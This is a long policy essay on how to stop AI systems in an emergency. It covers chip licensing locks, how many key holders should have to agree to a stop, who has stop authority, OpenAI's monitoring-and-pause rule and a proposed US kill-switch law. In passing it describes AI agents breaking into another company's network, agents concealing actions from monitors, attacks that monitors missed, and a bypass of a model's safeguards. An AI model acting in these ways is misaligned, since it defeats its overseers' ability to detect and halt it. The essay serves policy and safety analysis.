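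Frankel's disable code, which permanently switches off a missile's destruct device, is the feature least suited to AI. It was meant for use once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. No equivalent moment exists for AI, because a system that is safe to run today may need to be stopped next month. A code that permanently removed the need for licences would also be the most useful thing for an intruder to steal. An operator who fears losing contact with the authoriser could instead get a longer licence in advance, which would still expire.

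Even without these extra features, run permission has to work far more often than a PAL, because an AI chip is useless while locked, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades without any loss to its owner. Suppose a daily renewal has one chance in 10,000 of failing beyond repair. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6%. Among 1,000 data centres, about 36 would halt needlessly every year.

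The lock is also tied to the chip rather than the model. A stolen chip still needs permission to run, as a stolen warhead still needs its PAL code, but the lock can't stop a model that someone has copied onto older hardware without it. When the lock halts a chip, it stops every program running there, including harmless ones. Petrie hopes later versions could issue licences for particular models, which would make the halt more selective.

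Run permission is therefore a good counterpart to a PAL when someone may have chips they have no right to use, as Kennedy feared allies or mutineers might have the bombs. It is much less suitable when a lawful operator's own system goes wrong, because the operator can usually stop the system faster by other means.

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of a built-in off-switch. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure customers, but its arguments don't depend on that motive.

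Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management as well as data centres, and a switch that could disable them remotely would be a single point of failure. The company prefers several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut a system down.

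Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined users' trust. Nvidia also compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It would rather offer software tools that customers use knowingly and can refuse.

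CNAS had answered part of this argument the year before. It wanted operating licences that the user knows about, without secret monitoring or back doors, and mainly on the data-centre chips that export controls already cover. Medical scanners and game consoles would mostly be outside the scheme. That December, CNAS (2024) argued that controls built into chips can be good or bad depending on their design. One of its good examples is Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that makes sure an iPhone or MacBook runs only legitimate system software and helps deter theft.

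*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), from a project on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, also suggests that a chip could require a licence only for computations in a certain range of sizes. Smaller jobs would then continue even if the licensing system failed.

These replies deal with secrecy and reduce the number of people an outage would affect, but they do less about the single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove it from the chip, but all the blocks still depend on whoever issues the licences. An attack on the authoriser could halt chips in many places. Nvidia's comparison is arguably too mild here, because a dealer with a remote control has to act to stop the car, whereas a car that needed a licence from the dealer every few days would also stop if the dealer went bankrupt. Ansari adds that many governments would not accept a switch that gives another country such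 leverage over them.

Nvidia's alternative, software under the customer's control, is enough for a customer who wants to stop an agent, and most stops in use today work this way. It doesn't help if the customer is a smuggler, or if the agent has taken over the machines that run the software. Ma and Forzani want controls in hardware because an agent with broad access to a computer may be able to change any safeguard that runs on it.

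It is also unclear how far Nvidia's public position reflects what its engineers could do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the tracking required by the Chip Security Act. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, and it concerned tracking chips, which is easier than building an off-switch that nobody can abuse.

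### How many people should have to agree?

Joint consent applies the two-person rule to the stop itself. Suppose that three people hold keys to a stop. When a stop is needed, each fails to respond with probability 0.1. Over the same period, each wrongly triggers a stop with probability 0.001, whether through malice, deception or a mistake. (These figures are invented, and the calculation first assumes that the holders are independent.)

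Suppose any one of three parties can stop the system, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing a needed stop and a 0.1% chance of wrongly triggering one. The chance that all three miss a needed stop is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one wrongly triggers a stop is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%.

If two of the three have to agree, a stop is missed when at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A wrongful stop requires at least two wrongful triggers. With a probability of 0.001 for each, the same calculation gives about 0.0003%.

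If all three have to agree, one absence prevents a stop, so the chance of missing a necessary stop is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The chance of a wrongful stop is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

| Who can stop the system | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Any two together | 2.8% | 0.0003% |
| All three together | 27.1% | 0.0000001% |

The best rule depends on the harm from each mistake and on how often a stop is needed. As before, let *C* be the harm from a needless stop and *L* the harm from a missed one, and let *d* be the probability that a stop is needed during the period. Requiring two holders instead of one adds 0.027*dL* to the expected harm from missed stops and subtracts about 0.003*C* from the expected harm from needless ones. Requiring the second holder is worthwhile only if *C* is greater than about 9*dL*. If *d* is 1%, a needless stop has to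 do more than about 9% as much harm as a missed one.

A laboratory test with *C* = 1 and *L* = 99 falls well short of that, so any one person should be able to stop it. A payment network with *C* = 50 and *L* = 50 easily meets it, so two people should have to agree. Requiring the third holder's agreement as well is worthwhile only if *C* is greater than about 81,000*dL*. If *d* is 1%, a wrongful stop would have to be more than about 810 times as harmful as a missed one, which is hard to imagine for a system dangerous enough to need an emergency stop.

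Waiting for more people also takes longer. Suppose three holders each take an hour on average to answer a call, with independent, exponentially distributed delays, as engineers usually assume for such waits. On average, the first answer arrives after 20 minutes, the second after 50 minutes, and the third after an hour and 50 minutes.

### When the key holders fail together

The holders will not really be independent. One network failure can put all of them out of reach, and one misleading report can convince them all that nothing is wrong. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of a shared failure of this kind when a stop is needed. Suppose also that there is one chance in 10,000 that a single forged warning persuades all three to stop a harmless system. With these chances added to the earlier ones, the figures become:

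| Who can stop the system | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder | 2.1% | 0.31% |
| Any two together | 4.7% | 0.0103% |
| All three together | 28.6% | 0.01% |

The lowest figures in the first table rise the most. Missed stops become about 20 times as likely when any one holder can act, and the chance of a wrongful stop rises from one in a billion to one in 10,000 when all three are required. The third signature is now almost worthless, since it lowers the chance of a wrongful stop only from 0.0103% to 0.01% while preventing nearly a quarter of needed stops.

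In Anthropic's test of its monitoring, failures were far from independent. The monitor caught eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, so it caught at least a fifth of the attacks in each trial. If every attack had independently had a one-in-five chance of detection each time, about four would have escaped all ten trials, but 20 did. Running the monitor again did little good because it could not detect some of the attacks. Three officials who rely on the same monitor would tend to miss the same attacks.

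Three key holders who read the same briefing are therefore worth little more than one. It would be better to give them different sources of information, such as the developer's monitoring, customer reports and data-centre records. Keeping the key holders in different places, on different networks, would help against outages. These measures would not make the failures completely independent, so a designer should not rely on a figure like one in a billion.

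### Joint consent to run

With run permission, requiring more people to agree makes the system easier to stop rather than harder. If three authorisers must all approve a renewal, any one of them can stop the system by refusing or failing to answer. With the figures above, at least one would fail to answer 27.1% of the time, causing an outage instead of a missed stop. If any one of the three can renew the licence, the system halts only if none of them does.

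Ansari reports that one proposal would give this power to a group of governments and require all or a majority of them to approve an operating licence. Requiring all of them to approve might guard against any one country's misuse of AI, but it would also let any member shut off everyone else's AI by withholding approval. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about its shared start switch, which would give each party with a veto great power over the rest.

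The authorisers also couldn't consider each renewal individually. Petrie's calculations allow for a million chips, with a thousand blocks per chip and two licences a day per block. That is two billion licences a day, so computers would have to issue them. People could jointly decide which data centres were eligible, and the computers would follow that decision until those people changed it.

Joint consent suits a start switch better, because a training run that has not begun can usually wait. If a signatory does not reply, the organisers lose some time and can ask again, whereas a hospital whose licence is about to expire may not be able to wait.

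### Stopping alone, restarting together

The same reasoning favours requiring joint consent before restarting a system. If one of three people fails to approve a safe restart, the operator can ask again the next day, but a bad restart may do irreversible harm. A second person with an independent view of the evidence might have delayed OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July, though only if that person saw a danger the others had missed.

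Perez found that none of 40 AI governance instruments, including laws from the United States, Europe and Asia, fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. The staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a partial example to follow, since Anthropic blocked the reported bypass before the public regained access to Fable 5.

Joint consent suits restarts, and it also suits stops with wide effects, such as withdrawing a model from all its users. An intruder or a single mistaken official could do great harm with such a stop, and a delay of an hour may be tolerable if the people closest to the danger can halt their own part of the system in the meantime. An emergency stop for one agent, one test or one machine should not require a second person, because its effects are narrow, it has to work quickly, and the requirement would mostly lead to more missed stops.

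The two can also work in sequence. One person might be able to pause a widely used system for an hour but need a second person's agreement to keep it off longer. This gives the second person time to look at the evidence and limits the damage if the first was wrong. The rule would have to treat repeated pauses as one long stop, because otherwise one person could keep the system off indefinitely by pausing it every hour.

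## Who should be able to order an AI stopped?

The power to stop an AI system could go to the operator on duty, the developer, the cloud or chip provider, a government agency or an automatic monitor. Perez's incident study gives a rough idea of who stops harmful systems now and what is missing when nobody does.

### Who stops AI systems now

Perez began with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 to develop his classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

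The study counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went on with its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but that came too late to count. Many AI harms are over in seconds, so the 972 incidents without a stop, about 80% of the total, are less damning than they sound. The other 241 ended as follows:

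| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but something it needed was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal in 506 of these and technological in 126.

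In a legal gap, the system could have been stopped, but nobody had the authority to stop it or to make its owner do so. For years American courts used the COMPAS program to predict reoffending, although critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard the challenges let it continue and no other body stepped in. In a technical gap, a way to stop the system still had to be invented or built. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the car had nothing else that could have detected the danger in time.

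The missing piece was legal in 92% of economic harms, 90% of societal harms and 83% of informational harms, such as deepfakes, but in only 20% of physical harms. It was legal in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools but in 14% of those involving systems that acted with little supervision.

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez reviewed 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched, and changed five. The database lists things that went wrong, so it probably misses many stops that prevented harm.

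The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on Perez's instruction to the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. He chose this rule because he thought the main gap was the lack of a duty to take such content down. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to (506 − 249)/632, or 41%. Perez's milder test reversed 78 disputed cases and left the legal share at 68% or more. The evidence on agents is also limited. Only six of the 30 technical gaps among the least supervised systems involved software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

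### What each candidate can see and do

The operator on duty is closest to events and can act within minutes. But people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them, according to research that Perez reviews. Operators can also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June even though responders had found agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An operator can halt a system out of malice or because an impostor asks, but the damage is limited to the systems that operator runs.

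A bank or hospital that uses another company's model often notices a failure before the developer does. It can stop using the model at once but can't inspect it, so it may not be able to tell whether the fault affects only its own records or the developer's other customers too.

Developers have the test results, the model itself and reports from all their users, and they can withdraw a model everywhere. They can begin a shutdown quickly but may take a long time to complete it. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its tests within hours but did not end all training and use of the main model behind the attack until 25 July. The greater worry is that a developer loses money and reputation by stopping a model, so it is more likely to fail to stop one when it should than to stop one unnecessarily. Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind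 cover delaying development or release, but that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

A cloud provider can cut off the machines quickly, and an agent has little chance of persuading it not to. But the provider usually knows only which customer is using its machines, not what the customer's agent is doing or why. If one provider cuts the agent off, part of it may keep running on another's servers. A provider could also threaten to cut off a customer it competes with. A chip maker knows even less about what the agent is doing, and it cannot halt its chips after selling them unless they need permission to run.

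A government agency can act against a developer's interests and can weigh harm to people who are not the developer's customers. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two crashes. Agencies can also move fast with AI, as the June order to Anthropic showed, but they depend on developers for most of what they know about a model. An agency could also do the most damage by misusing the authority to stop a system, because an official could favour one company over another, punish a critic or shut down a whole product on weak grounds.

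An automatic monitor can watch every action and respond before a person has read the alert, but it detects only what its designers built it to detect. *OpenAI's Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation when an agent seems to be misreading its instructions. According to the guide, the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The agent also keeps working while the monitor checks, so a harmful action may be complete before the stop. Whoever sets the monitor's rules controls what it stops, and an intruder who can imitate suspicious behaviour can use it to halt a harmless system.

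### Delegating a stop in advance

Predelegation suits stopping an AI better than it suited nuclear war. Feaver and Geers's main objection was that a commander who can act alone can make an unauthorised strike look authorised. An engineer with standing authority to halt an agent could also abuse it, but colleagues can usually restart the agent the same day.

Their distinction between defending a network and striking back at another computer also applies to stopping AI systems. Halting an agent on one's own machines is close to blocking malicious traffic. Ordering another company's system halted is closer to a counterattack, because the person giving the order knows less about what else depends on that system. Many people can therefore have advance authority to halt agents on their own machines, but fewer should be able to order another company's system halted, and they should need better evidence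 before doing so.

OpenAI has delegated the first kind of stop to its own staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the steps behind its 30-minute rule:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
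3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring turns up worrying activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. Earlier monitoring left out some runs with tools. OpenAI estimates the new system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

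Eisenhower's commanders could act only if they were satisfied that certain conditions held, whereas OpenAI's responders must act unless they are satisfied that nothing is wrong. In June, the test kept running because people were unsure. Under the new rule, that uncertainty should lead to a pause.

The time limit is a compromise between pausing harmless runs and letting dangerous ones continue. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitor raises 1,000 urgent alerts, of which ten are real. If responders can clear 90% of the 990 false alerts in 30 minutes, they pause the other 99 harmless runs. With two hours, they might clear 98% and pause only about 20, but each real danger could continue for another hour and a half, or 15 hours in all. The longer limit avoids 79 needless pauses, so it is worthwhile only if one needless pause does more harm than about 11 minutes of a dangerous system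 running, which is unlikely when the paused run is a laboratory test.

A pause within an hour or so would have been fast enough for the July attack, which went on for days. It would be far too slow for an agent that deletes records or transfers money. Perez suggests delaying the effects of such actions, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable, so that a person has time to step in.

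It is less clear whether OpenAI's pause is automatic. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems "will automatically pause the work". OpenAI's August post leaves the pause to the teams and describes no automatic shutdown, even for the most serious alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes a pause that staff carry out. If nobody answered the page, an automatic pause would still take effect when the 30 minutes ran out, but a pause that relied on staff would not, and the agent would keep running.

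OpenAI says that one of its products already has a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Automating a laboratory pause would be a modest extension of this. It would be much less dangerous than automating a nuclear response, because a false alarm would interrupt some research but could not start a war.

An automatic pause would also fail if responders wrongly dismissed the alert. Their evidence may be misleading because the monitor examines, in part, the model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was aware of this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. One remedy is to let any one responder pause the activity but require two to dismiss a highest-priority alert. Dismissing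 an alert keeps a possibly dangerous system running, so it deserves the same care as a restart.

A company can give its staff the authority to stop an agent, but that authority does not extend to the other companies that keep the agent running. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez wants an agent to go into use only after every company that would have to help stop it is bound by a plan for interrupting it.

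### What existing laws allow

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The proportion is a little misleading, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and many others are voluntary. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it.

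Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It requires the company that supplies such a system to ensure that the people overseeing it can intervene in it or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state, specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or give any public authority the right to press it.

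Under Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation must suspend its use of a high-risk system, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous. Authorities can order a recall, which Article 3 defines broadly enough to include disabling a system already in use. But they may give the company up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long in an emergency. The European Commission can also require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, the kind that many other systems run on. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

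South Korea comes closer to having an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law doesn't specify which agency should act, so several agencies might wait for one another or give conflicting instructions. In Vietnam, developers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures, which can include suspending the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

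### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no law that gives an agency the power to halt a running AI system. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, co-author of the bill against nuclear first use, and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create that power. The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

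The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Secretary would update these definitions annually. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

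Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a system or moving its work to a backup.

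The Secretary could order a stop after determining that one of these had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator had not intended, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
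- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two require no harm. Read literally, they could cover many ordinary faults, since AI systems often do things their developers did not intend. But the bill requires a proportionate response.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem behind the June order. But all four triggers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in happened during a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill's text does not settle the point. The June order came after researchers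 found a way around a model's safeguards, with no known harm, so it is hard to fit under any of the four triggers.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check compliance and report to Congress on the incident, the determination behind the order, and the action the order required.

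Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Either fine would require notice and a hearing. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered systems, so the higher fine would be ruinous. For a company with a hundred times that revenue, the fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

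A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill has no clause on how long an order lasts or how service resumes.

Perez objects that orders would go to the company that operates the system, not to the providers of its computing power. A cloud company that sells access to a covered model might qualify as an operator, but one that only rents out machines would not. He also criticises the lack of a time limit and of conditions for restarting. His objection that the Secretary could react only to a completed incident is less convincing, since concealment or a loss of control might come well before any serious harm.

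The bill's supporters include the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, and its sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll showed support for requiring that capability, which is easier to defend than the Secretary's power to use it. As of 4 October 2026, according to Perez, Congress had not enacted the bill. Moran was its only cosponsor, and the House had referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity.

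### Who checks a lawful order given without good reason?

A code can show that a stop order came from the Secretary of Homeland Security, but not that the Secretary had a good reason for it, just as the codes in a missile crew's safe could not show Major Hering whether the president was sane. Nuclear reformers had to fit their checks into the few minutes before a launch because a launch could not be undone. Most AI stops are reversible, so they can also be checked afterwards.

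Requiring a second signature is the main way to check a stop order before it takes effect. The consultation in the AI Kill Switch Act is a weaker check, because the Secretary can ignore the advice. Making the advice binding might not add much, since the president appoints and can dismiss all three officials, and they would probably be relying on the same report. A signatory outside that chain, such as a judge on call, would be more independent, but getting the signature would take longer, and in an emergency the signatory would have little time to learn the facts. A second signature is therefore more useful for extending a stop than for starting one.

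Courts are more independent than any official in the same administration, but they are often slow. A dispute between LinkedIn and a company that collected data from its site lasted more than five years. Judges can act much faster when the law and the evidence are ready, and American courts have issued emergency orders to disable networks of hijacked computers. Under the bill, a company could go to court immediately, but the court would have no deadline for ruling. The government lifted the June restrictions after 18 days, and a court without a deadline would probably have taken longer to decide such a case.

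Perez proposes that emergency orders expire automatically after a short period unless the agency makes a fresh case for them, so nobody would have to prove an order wrong to end it. If the June order had lasted seven days at a time, officials would have had to justify it again on 19 June and 26 June, with more evidence each time about what other models could do. Perez cites a 2013 emergency rule with a fixed end date, which covered unattended trains carrying dangerous goods.

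Expiry creates a risk that a justified stop may lapse by mistake. If a danger lasts 60 days, a seven-day order needs eight renewals. With a 1 in 100 chance of missing each renewal, the chance of a lapse is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. A 30-day order needs one renewal, which reduces the risk to 1%, but an unjustified order can do four times as much damage before anyone has to defend it. The law can make a lapse less dangerous by specifying that expiry ends the government's compulsion but does not give permission to restart, so the company would still have to satisfy its own restart rules.

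The other checks depend on a written record of reasons, though the record prevents nothing by itself. A court cannot easily test unwritten reasons, and an official renewing an order should have to show what has changed. The bill requires the report to Congress to include the determination behind an order, but it sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the Secretary to explain the order to the company. If publishing the evidence would help attackers, the agency could give the full version to a court and publish a summary. Companies should also keep records, including of decisions *not* to stop. If OpenAI's staff had written down why they let the test continue on 27 June, and passed the note to a second person the next morning, someone might have looked again.

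The best safeguards for emergency stop orders are probably a short expiry, written reasons from the start, a second signature for any extension, and a court that must rule by a deadline if the order is still in dispute. These safeguards protect less well when even a brief stop does lasting harm, so an agency that wants to halt a hospital's system should need the second signature before the stop, unless the danger is immediate.

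None of these checks applies to a request. In June 2026 the government also asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6, and Perez reports that the company complied under protest. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat such a request as an order, but it has no actual order to appeal. Requiring officials to put requests to stop or delay a system in writing would at least leave a record.

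### Ending the emergency and approving a restart

Eisenhower's instructions gave a commander authority only until he could reach the president again. Emergency authority over an AI system needs a similar limit. An operator who pauses an agent at night should hand the decision to a more senior person by a fixed time, and an agency's emergency power should end when the order expires. The handover should also require proof of identity, because an intruder who can't get past a stopped system's defences may pose as the official who can restart it.

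Neither the developer nor the agency that ordered the stop should decide alone when to restart the system, because both have conflicts of interest. The developer understands the fault best, but it loses money while the system is off. The agency may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and its officials will get more blame for a disaster after a restart than for a few extra weeks of delay.

OpenAI was cautious in some respects after July. It reviewed each kind of work separately, gave priority to safety research, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. It also required restarted models to run in a restricted environment with extra monitoring and review. But OpenAI set these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. That may be acceptable for a small test, but someone outside the developer should also have to approve restarting a model that has attacked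 another company.

Independent evaluators could fill that role. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing them inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has followed. The arrangement is voluntary and rests on contracts, and it does not necessarily let evaluators block a company's decision. A law could require their approval before a company restarts a system after a serious incident.

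Perez wants an agency's stop order to specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. The company would then know what to fix, and the agency could not keep adding demands. An evaluator would check the repair, and the agency would have a fixed period to accept the result or give reasons for refusing.

The law also has to specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer a company's request to reconsider an order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, silence counts as a refusal, so an official could keep a system off by doing nothing. Treating silence as approval would be worse after a serious incident, because a dangerous system could restart while the agency was short of staff. The law could instead send unanswered requests to a court, keeping the system off and giving the judges a deadline.
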